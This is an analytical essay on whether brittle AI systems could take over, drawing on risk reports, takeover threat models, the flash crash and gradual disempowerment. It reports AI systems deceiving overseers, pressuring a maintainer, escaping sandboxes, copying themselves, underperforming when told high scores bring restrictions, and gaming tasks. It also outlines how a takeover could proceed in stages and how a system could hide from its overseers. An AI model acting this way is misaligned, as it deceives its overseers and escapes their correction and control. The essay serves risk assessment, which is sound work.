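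Accidents with proteins are somewhat easier to imagine, because a researcher could order a new protein without knowing it was harmful. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann and colleagues, refers to "intentional or accidental synthesis" of genes for hazardous proteins, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that new techniques could produce such proteins "inadvertently, or malevolently". These warnings are reasonable, but they are much weaker evidence than an actual case would be. Screening would help here too, and an honest customer would have no reason to evade it.

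Hacking is different because the test intrusions harmed organizations that nobody meant to attack. If GPT-4o contributed to the harm its users suffered, that was also unintended.

The Morris worm involved both misuse and misbehavior. Morris intended to break into other people's computers, which was misuse, and the law he was convicted under did not require him to have intended any damage. The overload was misbehavior caused by a badly chosen number.

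If version A covers harm that people do with AI on purpose, the one-skill argument is a strong objection to it, though the 737 MAX crashes had already refuted version A. The argument is much weaker against version B, the claim that a brittle system can't do serious harm by pursuing a goal nobody intended. In misuse, a person provides the goal, makes the plan and deals with surprises. A system with an unintended goal would have to do most of this alone or get people to do it unwittingly. That is feasible in hacking, where every step happens on a computer. Causing harm through biology would take much more than skill in that field, because the system would have to find someone to do the laboratory work and keep that person from asking what the work was for.

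## The case that takeover requires broad competence

A system trying to cause harm through biology would have to recruit people for the laboratory work and keep them from asking questions. A takeover would involve many problems like these. This is the main reason version C, the claim that a brittle system cannot take over, is harder to refute than A or B.

In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings, defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" as humans do today (quoted in *Driverless*, Wells 2026). Under this definition, anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

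A takeover is the extreme case of what the two International AI Safety Reports call active loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that undermine human control. In milder cases, people may be unable to delete a program that still has no power over them. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, points out that computer viruses have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse.

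The case for version C has four premises:

1. People would resist and adapt, so a takeover attempt would keep running into novel situations.
2. Nobody can fully rehearse a takeover, so the system would have to get many of those situations right the first time.
3. A takeover requires many different skills, and a serious weakness in one of them could ruin the attempt.
4. After winning, the system would have to keep its machines and supplies going, or it would lose what it had gained.

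If all four are true, a takeover requires broad competence.

### Which abilities?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known list, which has six "superpowers": strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving one's own intelligence. In his takeover scenario, a machine improves itself, prepares in secret, and acts openly only once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom thought building a machine with even one of these superpowers would probably require solving the whole problem of general intelligence.

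Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets a lower bar, with three conditions. The system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. It must make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. It must also have strategic awareness, meaning that its model represents fairly accurately what it would gain by having power over people. A system could meet these conditions and still be bad at poetry or plumbing. "Broad" in version C therefore has to mean broad across the tasks that bring power, and a chatbot's silly mistakes on other tasks are weak evidence about whether it has this competence.

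Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities relevant to loss of control. All of them appeared in some form in tests and incidents by the end of 2026, but with large gaps.

| Ability | A sign of it | A gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting autonomously on long plans | Claude models worked on break-ins for 10 to 34 hours without human help | People had set the task, and basic methods were enough |
| Deception | Claude Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless | Someone had already challenged its code in public |
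| Inferring what people believe and want | It invented supporters to put social pressure on a software maintainer | The maintainer still refused |
| Knowing its own situation | Leading models often recognize that they are in a test | Mythos 5 took the real internet for a simulation |
| Evading oversight | OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed environment and coordinated on an unapproved message board | OpenAI found out and disclosed it |
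| Persuasion | AI-written content can be as effective as human writing in experiments | Nobody has shown that it can hold the loyalty of a large group |
| Copying itself and adapting | In a laboratory, a model copied what it took to be its own code to new servers | As of February, models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting computers |

In the second edition of the safety report, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents fail on longer tasks, lose track of their progress and often can't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Part of that assessment was soon out of date, because a few months later Mythos 5 got past a series of unexpected obstacles to reach PyPI.

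Their main point has held up better. They argue that loss of control would require several of these abilities in combination, in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. The signs in the table come from different models in different settings, and no single system has combined all these abilities in that way.

### Resistance and rehearsal

People change their behavior when they are attacked. Programmers had fixes for the Morris worm ready within days, and a system trying to take over would provoke a much larger response. Governments might disconnect networks, cut the power to data centers or bomb them, and the system could not have learned from its training exactly how they would do this.

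Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, explains why some systems would do badly at this point. A machine built from a huge number of rules of the form "if X, then do Y" could reliably tidy a house or run a social media account, behaving as though it had a goal. But since nothing in it searches for ways to reach that goal, Grace wouldn't expect it "to find new and strange routes" there. It would stop being effective once people blocked the usual routes.

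The usual objection is that resistance might be weak. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. The intrusions by Claude models support him, since two of the affected organizations hadn't noticed them. A system could also avoid resistance by hiding, as in Bostrom's scenario.

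That objection is strong for the early stages of a takeover but weaker for the later ones. A stolen password can go unnoticed for months, but an army will notice if it loses control of its weapons. Hiding also takes skill, because the system has to know what its overseers can see and behave normally for as long as they are watching.

The competence a takeover needs depends partly on the quality of human institutions, so no fixed level of competence separates harmless systems from dangerous ones. Bengio says that the minimum abilities needed for loss of control in general depend on the system's access and rise if safeguards improve.

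The second premise, that a takeover can't be rehearsed, is true of the takeover as a whole but not of every part. An AI system can practise break-ins in private and persuasion in ordinary conversations with millions of users. It can't practise dealing with several governments that realize what is happening and respond together, because that has never happened. Even a good simulation would rest on guesses about how frightened people would behave.

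In Patel's summary, Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data center could still have abilities that leave humans little chance of competing with it. He may be right, but such a system would have to apply what it learned in simulations to a world that differs from them, which a brittle system does badly. His argument is therefore a reason to expect that AI won't stay brittle, but it doesn't show that a brittle system could take over.

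### Ten stages in a row

To judge the premise about many skills, suppose a takeover has ten stages, such as escaping from the developer's computers, obtaining money, and disabling the armed forces. Suppose also that the system must succeed at all of them, and that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the others.

| Chance of success at each stage | Chance of completing all ten |
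| --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

Witkin argues that a system too unreliable for office work is also too unreliable to take over the world, because the chance of failure compounds over a long plan. A system that succeeds at each stage half the time would be impressive by ordinary standards, but it would complete a ten-stage plan only about once in a thousand attempts.

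But the stages of a real plan wouldn't be independent, because the same underlying ability would help with many of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system is broadly competent. If it is, it succeeds at each stage 99% of the time, and if it isn't, only 1% of the time. Its average chance at any one stage is still 50%, but its chance of completing all ten is now 45%. An early success can also make later stages easier, since money buys computers and stolen credentials give access to more systems. But if it raises the alarm, it can make every later stage harder.

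So multiplying average success rates can badly understate the danger from a system whose abilities are uncertain. This is less of a problem when we know the system is brittle, because nearly all of that 45% comes from the possibility that the system is broadly competent, and evidence of real brittleness would rule that out.

A system can also sometimes retry a failed stage. If it has a 50% chance at each of ten stages and gets three independent tries at each, its chance of completing all ten rises from 0.1% to 26%. With five tries it is 73%. But some stages allow only one try. If the open confrontation with a government is the only such stage and the other nine allow five tries, the chance falls to 38%, and it can't exceed 50% however many tries the other stages allow. These figures also assume that nobody notices the failures, which is doubtful for most stages.

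### Helpers and teams

A plan of this kind is no more likely to succeed than its weakest stage. A system with a 99% chance at each of nine stages and a 10% chance at the tenth would complete all ten about 9% of the time. If it found someone who could raise its chance at the tenth to 90%, it would complete all ten about 82% of the time. A system with uneven abilities therefore has a lot to gain from help.

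People could provide the help. Someone who works at a power company knows how to handle unexpected problems there, so a system that can pay, deceive or blackmail that person doesn't need that skill itself. But helpers can refuse, get suspicious or talk to the police. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept its code only had to say no, and a takeover would depend on a great many people who could also refuse.

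Some helpers might act knowingly. Bengio notes that a single motivated person could hand control to a sufficiently capable system by ordering it to resist interference and ignore all later instructions. A takeover that somebody ordered, the exception mentioned at the start, doesn't require an unintended goal, but the system would still need competence because everyone else would try to stop it. If the people who started the takeover kept control, it would be a human seizure of power using AI, which version C doesn't cover.

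Help could also come from other AI systems. One might be good at hacking, another at persuasion and a third at managing money. Grace gives a reason to take this seriously, although the essay is mostly sceptical of AI takeover. Grace argues that human power comes mainly from large numbers of people sharing knowledge and working together, and very little from individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. One machine somewhat smarter than a person therefore shouldn't be expected to match a whole society, but a large population of machines might. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would coordinate better than humans.

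The objection shows that no individual model needs every skill. Version C still holds if "the system" means the whole team, because a team that can hack, persuade, plan and recover from surprises has broad competence even if none of its members does. Something also has to divide up the work and change the plan when part of it fails. But the objection does count against a common use of version C, which is to test one model, find a weakness and conclude that nothing built from that model could be dangerous.

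### One skill that supplies the others

Bostrom allowed for an exception to his view. He could imagine an AI that was skilled at designing molecular machines and bad at everything else, but whose inventions were so far ahead of existing technology that it didn't need other skills. Such a system would still need somebody to build and use what it designed, so it is a better example of a narrow tool giving a person enormous power than of an AI taking over.

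AI research is a more realistic candidate. The 2025 report's list of abilities includes developing AI, which Bengio says can enable other abilities. A system that was good at AI research and mediocre at everything else couldn't take over, but it might help to build a successor that could. Version C would still be true, since the successor would be broadly competent, but it would no longer be reassuring, because the narrow system would have caused the danger.

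Christiano's short-term worry is of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that AI development is increasingly automated, which rapidly increases the quality and quantity of research.

### Keeping the machines running

Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people currently supply all of them. If an AI system drove those people away or killed them, it would soon fail unless robots could do their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2020 essay on persuasion tools, expects superintelligence fairly soon. But according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, he thinks that once general AI exists in data centers, the main limit on its influence will be physical embodiment and infrastructure.

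An AI system wouldn't have to do the maintenance itself, though. If it controlled money, communications or weapons, it could keep people at work by paying or threatening them, as human dictators do. This would still count as a takeover under Christiano's definition, which requires only that the machines be in charge. The fourth premise therefore doesn't prove that a takeover must wait for advanced robots. It does mean that the system would have to govern, and keep governing through strikes, sabotage and shortages, which takes a broad range of skills.

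A system that could seize power but not govern might lose that power within a year. This wouldn't count as a takeover, because the survivors could take the power back, but a great many people could die in the meantime.

The most serious objection to the argument is that people may already have completed many of the stages of a takeover. According to Bengio and colleagues, the risk is affected by a system's surroundings, including how critical the things are that it works with, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. If companies and governments give AI systems control of factories, payments and weapons because the systems are useful, a later takeover has fewer stages left. In the earlier example, a system with a 50% chance at each of ten stages had a 0.1% chance overall. If people had already completed seven of those stages for it, its chance would be 12.5%.

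This weakens all four premises. A system that already runs a power grid has practised running it, needs fewer new skills and may meet less resistance. It would still need some competence to stop people from switching it off. But the reassurance from version C depends on how power is divided between people and machines today, and it will shrink if people keep handing power to machines.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

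The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different doubt in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They observe that the standard argument for AI risk relies on two claims. The first is that machines will become more intelligent than people and could then escape human control. The second, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible or absurd goal.

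Müller and Cannon hold that "intelligence" means one thing in the claim that AI could escape human control and another in the orthogonality thesis. Escaping human control would take general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on whether their goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a given goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might be too limited to take over, while one with general intelligence might reconsider its terrible goal.

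If they are right, the case for version C becomes stronger and more comforting. A takeover would require broad competence, and an AI with that competence might reconsider whether to attempt one.

But the risk argument can be restated using only the instrumental sense. The skills on Bostrom's list are all ways of getting things done, and a machine could apply all of them well in new situations without any inclination to revise its goals. Being able to think about ethics is also different from acting on it. A good con artist, for example, understands what the victim cares about. In the simulation by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks that, by its own account, would harm real people. The model may have had other reasons for going ahead, but the result shows that a system can state a moral fact without acting on it.

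The complaint about wording is fair, and the word "badly" causes the same problem in the argument from brittleness to safety. Philosophy alone can't settle whether a machine could become broadly skilled without also learning to question its goals.

### When developers argue that a model is too weak

AI companies use a version of this inference when deciding whether a model is safe to release. They argue that a catastrophe would require a certain ability that the model lacks, so the risk is low.

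Anthropic made this argument about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research in its February 2026 risk report. If AI could do the work of scientists by itself, it might speed up dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace even the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of catastrophe by this route was therefore very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the evidence in detail.

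Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at one in a million.

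Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50%, and one never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it points out that following up only on worrying answers could bias the result. METR also thought the survey's wording might lead employees to understate what the model could do. For example, the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

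METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the model's months of public use without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, which is a weakness in the arrangement, but it removed nothing from the text.

A convincing argument of this kind has to establish several things about the model.

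A low score may mean only that the testers didn't find the right way to ask. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 scientists, gives the example of a system that provided bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. It concludes that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful ability. A model may also perform below its ability during testing. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

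**The case assumes that the result holds for the best scaffold anyone is likely to build.** A better scaffold alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on unfamiliar puzzles from very low to very high. "Modest" improvements over three months may be a poor guide to what determined users can do in a year. METR was especially doubtful that employees could judge the upper limits of a model they hadn't used for long.

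**The argument covers the access the model will really have.** A model that could do little damage from a chat window might do much more from inside its developer's network, where it could reach valuable computers and unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of this risk that METR ran at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

**The catastrophe must require the missing ability.** METR thought Anthropic's argument had a gap here. A model that can't completely replace researchers might still speed up research enormously if it ran every experiment and analyzed every result while people chose only the overall direction.

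An argument that a model is too brittle to take over must meet the same requirements. Meeting them is difficult whatever the model, and more difficult if it scores near the top of every available test.

Anthropic's risk assessments have become less confident. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed the company's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, reports that the company has since raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and that it kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

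If a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, it can argue that the model isn't inclined to. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested for this inclination by giving seven leading models 2,800 tasks as administrators of a simulated computer system. They looked for attempts to gain resources or permissions that a task didn't require, avoid oversight, or resist being shut down. After correcting for errors by the AI judges, they estimated that the rate of such attempts was between zero and about 5%, depending on the model.

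These results are fairly reassuring about routine work. But companies run agents millions of times, so even a 1% rate would produce many cases. The summer's intrusions also happened under much greater pressure than ordinary administration involves. Azarm and colleagues found that other faults were more common, including agents gaming the task and resisting changes to their goals.

### How expert judgment has moved

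In January 2025, Bengio reported that experts agreed that current systems were too weak to create "any meaningful risk of active loss of control". They disagreed about the next several years, with views on loss of control ranging from implausible to likely.

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues similarly judged that systems at the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, but they added more qualifications. Models had become better at planning and at undermining oversight, and they had begun to recognize tests, which made their abilities harder to measure.

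Nine months later, Christiano told the Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He also spoke of "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He told Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

Christiano is one of the most experienced people in the field and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but his forecast is his own and doesn't establish a consensus. The two safety reports described existing systems, while he was predicting what developers would build next, so he could accept all the reports' conclusions about loss of control and still be alarmed.

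His forecast doesn't contradict version C either. It rests on the possibility of AI that is "much better than humans at almost everything", and he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes the scenario he has in mind, in which a swarm of agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself out. Billions of superhumanly capable copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. If a takeover could come only from superintelligence, a full-speed risk above 10% would mean that superintelligence leads to a takeover more than 30% of the time. That is extremely pessimistic about human control over competent machines, but it doesn't assume that brittle machines could take over.

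Christiano and the defenders of version C disagree mainly about how long AI will remain too brittle. Anthropic's survey covered only the next three months. By the time METR (2026) published its review on May 8, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither Anthropic's argument nor METR's agreement with it applied to that model.

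## Large-scale harm without a capable adversary

Version C concerns AI systems that seize power. It leaves open whether AI could wreck an economy, or leave people permanently unable to run their own affairs, when no system is trying to take control. Failures might spread through systems that depend on one another, which requires very little skill from the machines. People might also hand so much work to machines that they lose their influence, but the machines would need a great deal of skill to take on that much work.

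### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account of spreading failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it, so the operators thought it was shut. They misinterpreted a high water level and cut back the emergency cooling. None of these faults alone would have ruined the reactor.

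Perrow thought small faults combine like this in systems with two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly sets off the next, with no time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so confusion in one department rarely spreads to the others. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both, and Perrow argued that such systems will have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful the staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

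He also doubted that the obvious remedies would work well. Extra safety devices add parts, which can interact in new ways. People running a complex system need freedom to improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for that and so requires strict procedures, and an organization can't easily provide both.

Other researchers objected that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet have very few serious accidents. This record is a good reason to doubt that accidents are unavoidable. A forecast of an accident "sooner or later" is also hard to test. Perrow's description of how faults spread can be right even if careful organizations often stop them.

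Such a system can fail without any part of it being clever. At Boeing and Knight Capital, a single flawed program did the damage because it had too much access or acted too fast. Coupled programs can also fail in combination even when each does roughly what its owner wanted.

### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, studies the trading records of the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and quotes the official investigation at length.

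At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with investors already nervous, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". That rule would be sensible on most days, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But that afternoon, high-speed trading firms were buying contracts and reselling them almost immediately, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Volume therefore rose without many new buyers, and the program sold faster in response.

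A simplified model shows how this can get out of hand. Suppose other traders would exchange *B* contracts a minute anyway, and each contract the program sells changes hands another *m* times within the minute. Then:

program's sales next minute = 0.09 × (B + (1 + m) × its sales this minute)

If nobody resells the contracts, the program's sales settle at about 10% of *B*. If each contract changes hands five extra times, sales settle at about 20%. If each changes hands more than roughly ten extra times, sales grow every minute until something stops them. The real market was more complicated, but the model shows how two reasonable rules can be dangerous together.

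High-speed traders and other short-term intermediaries could not absorb the sale. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. They also found that the high-speed traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. Those programs traded much as they had on the previous three days, and this contributed to the market disruption that afternoon.

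By 2:45 p.m., buy orders in the E-mini market had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that runs the exchange, told the US Senate that the index contract then fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. This set off an automatic safeguard that stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

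Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the federal agency that regulates futures trading, blamed no single culprit for the crash but thought the links between markets had made it worse. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market by placing huge orders that he planned to cancel. If his orders contributed to the crash, it was partly a case of misuse, but one trader could not have done nearly as much damage in a loosely coupled market.

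### The false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command. According to RFE/RL, he thought it odd that an American attack would begin with only five missiles. He also didn't entirely trust the newly installed system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He decided the alarm was false. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

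The case closely resembles Alan Bundy's missile-defense example. Petrov had the skill in novel situations that the warning system lacked. He had never seen a real attack, but he could work out what one would probably look like.

In the false alarm described in Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the warning system's mistake reached a person whose job was to report it. The piece concludes that a nuclear war is as likely to start by accident as on purpose, but one false alarm, or even several, can't establish that the two are equally likely.

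### What might have happened without the brakes

Nobody can know what either event would have become if the pause or Petrov had not been there, so any answer is conjecture.

During the flash crash, the five-second pause applied only to the E-mini, not to individual shares. Some of those shares fell to absurd prices, but most had recovered by about 3:08, once people had time to check their data and saw that nothing had happened to the companies. This suggests that the whole market would probably have recovered without the pause too, after larger losses, although the E-mini's recovery may have helped the shares. A crash just before the market closed could have been worse. Lenders might have used the closing prices to demand more collateral overnight, which would have forced more sales the next morning and might have bankrupted some firms. Society could recover even from that economy-wide harm.

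If Petrov had passed on the satellite warning in 1983, the most likely result would have been a frightening few minutes in Moscow. The Soviet Union had organized its nuclear forces mainly to survive an attack and retaliate afterwards, so its leaders would have had a strong reason to wait for more evidence. The popular story that Petrov saved the world assumes they would have fired as soon as they received a warning. The reflection that caused the false alarm could still have killed many millions of people if the Soviet Union had connected the satellites directly to the missiles.

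Linked failures could therefore cause harm far beyond a local accident even if the systems have almost no competence, provided they have enough access and act too fast for people to step in. This would be a larger counterexample to version A, but it would not refute version C, because no machine would hold power afterwards. An automatic nuclear launch might still do irrecoverable damage, so version C would not guarantee survival even if it were true.

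### Looking for hazards inside AI companies

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have methods for finding accidents of this kind before they happen. One approach, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, either a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. Even when no part has broken, an accident can happen if the feedback is missing, the action comes too late, or the controller misunderstands the process. Missing feedback contributed to Knight Capital's loss.

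Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted this approach to AI. They point out that the AIs in a system might create a hazard even when each one operates exactly as its developers trained it. They wrote prompts to help safety staff look for such hazards, and tried them on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their analysis covers only a simple arrangement with one controller, and leaves out systems with several AI agents or no single controller, where a chain reaction is hardest to foresee.

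Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three related methods to an imagined AI company whose coding agents can change its own software. They define loss of control inside a company as the point at which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. One of their concerns is a 30-minute monitoring delay. At the rate Knight Capital lost money, such a delay would have cost it about $300 million before anyone knew there was a problem.

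Carlucci and colleagues also looked for gaps in AI companies' published rules. The rules name someone who can expand a model's use but nobody with the matching power to cut it back, and they don't specify who can order a pause. Reviewers check each software change separately, so a long series of harmless-looking changes could weaken a company's safeguards without anyone approving the overall result.

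These are gaps in public documents, and the companies may have filled them privately. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same methods might find different hazards. The methods also don't produce probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues rejected numerical estimates partly because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, which leaves no record to calculate from. Their results are useful as a list of things to fix, and most of the fixes would help equally with clumsy and cunning agents.

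### Getting what you measure

A slow weakening of safeguards is a small example of passive loss of control, in which people give up control by relying on AI systems instead of losing it through the systems' own actions. Bengio and colleagues list risks to human autonomy as "systemic" and separate from malfunctions, which makes sense because these risks can arise without a malfunction.

Paul Christiano described how this might happen to a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first part of the essay distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime, and persuading people is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that score well, so it helps most with goals that are easy to measure.

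For a while, people would notice when a measure went wrong and correct it, much as OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable update to GPT-4o. Christiano expected the world to eventually become too complex for people to make such corrections themselves, so they would give that job to AI that also pursued something measurable. A police force might then keep complaints low by hiding its failures, and company owners might see excellent reports about firms they no longer influenced. There might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, especially since people really would be getting richer at first.

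The second part of the essay is about systems that tend to expand their own influence, as some companies and corrupt officials do. These systems behave well as long as good behavior brings them more influence. Then a war or a cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, which pushes others outside the conditions they were trained for, and those fail too.

This collapse resembles the accidents Perrow describes, and Christiano calls the machines "potentially brittle". He thinks it differs from an ordinary accident because it would leave behind influence-seeking systems that are too sophisticated to get rid of. Making the collapse permanent would therefore take competence, even if brittleness started it.

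In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that the essay misled readers into thinking no machines would take control by force. Christiano agreed that there had been a misunderstanding and said that controlling the military was a central example of the influence he meant. The essay's second part therefore describes a takeover, and version C applies to it.

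Shulman also doubted that the world described in the first part would last. He argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to repair the damage, while people who could no longer repair it would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano accepted that this period could look brief to an outside observer. If so, passive loss of control is dangerous mainly because it can lead to a takeover, and the competence required for a takeover still matters.

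### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a passive loss of control that could become permanent without any system seeking power. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate the effect of this need, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

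In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, much less of the money would go to people, and companies would have less reason to produce things for them.

Governments also need taxes, cooperation, and police officers and soldiers who obey orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to states funded by oil, which need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. The comparison has some merit, but Norway has a large oil income and remains a democracy. Strong institutions can evidently withstand much of this pressure, at least if they predate the money.

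Competition would keep the process going even if many people disliked it. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that refused to automate its economy or army would fall behind its rivals. Some remedies would move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would rely on a state that no longer needed them.

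The milder outcome would be a rich society in which people have little say. In the worse outcome, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford basic necessities. Each AI system might follow its instructions throughout.

### How good would the AI have to be?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and lists the competence involved as "variable". That label is right for a single system but misleading for the whole process, because the pathway the paper describes begins with AI capable enough to spread widely and displace workers. Kulveit and colleagues likewise assume machines that can compete with people in almost every role.

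Competing doesn't require perfect reliability, because an employer also cares about price:

expected cost of a job = price + error rate × cost of an error

Suppose a person charges $50 for a job and gets 1% of jobs wrong, while an AI system charges $1 and gets 5% wrong. If an error costs $200, the person costs $52 per job on average and the AI costs $11, so the employer will choose the AI even though it makes five times as many mistakes. The AI is cheaper whenever an error costs less than $1,225. Employers also tend to ignore costs that fall on others, as Michigan's unemployment agency did.

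Brittleness would still slow the process. If AI handles only routine cases, institutions need people for the unusual ones, and those people can strike, resign or refuse. Full disempowerment therefore requires AI that can also handle most novel situations. But a government that needed only a twentieth of its population might serve only that twentieth, so most people could lose their influence well before AI could do everything.

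Gradual disempowerment thus requires broad competence, much as takeover does, but it doesn't require hostile intent. AI may be closer to that competence than it was when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025, because the best models have since learned to solve unfamiliar puzzles. However, a puzzle score is weak evidence that a model could replace a nurse or a factory manager.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes a scenario proposed by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken a society until it collapses irreversibly. Fairly mediocre AI could contribute to all of these. It is less clear why the collapse would be irreversible, because societies have rebuilt themselves after wars and depressions. A permanent collapse would need some further cause,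 such as machines that people could no longer remove.

### Brakes, protest and luck

Sceptics can reply that people add safeguards that stop a system when it fails. After the flash crash, Chilton called for more automatic trading pauses, and regulators introduced them for individual shares. This is strong evidence that tightly linked systems can become safer without becoming smarter. But pauses work best where stopping is harmless. A stock exchange can close for five seconds or even a day, but a hospital or a power grid can't. Somebody also has to foresee which kinds of failure should trigger a pause.

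Another reply is that people would resist. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the protests, political movements and changes of attitude that would counteract it. This is a fair criticism of any forecast of a smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. It is uncertain whether resistance or corporate influence would win. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

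People are also much better at correcting failures they can see. Everyone watching the market during the flash crash of May 6, 2010 knew that something was wrong. In the first part of Christiano's essay, the measurements look good because the systems are optimizing them, so people don't get the usual warning that they need to act.

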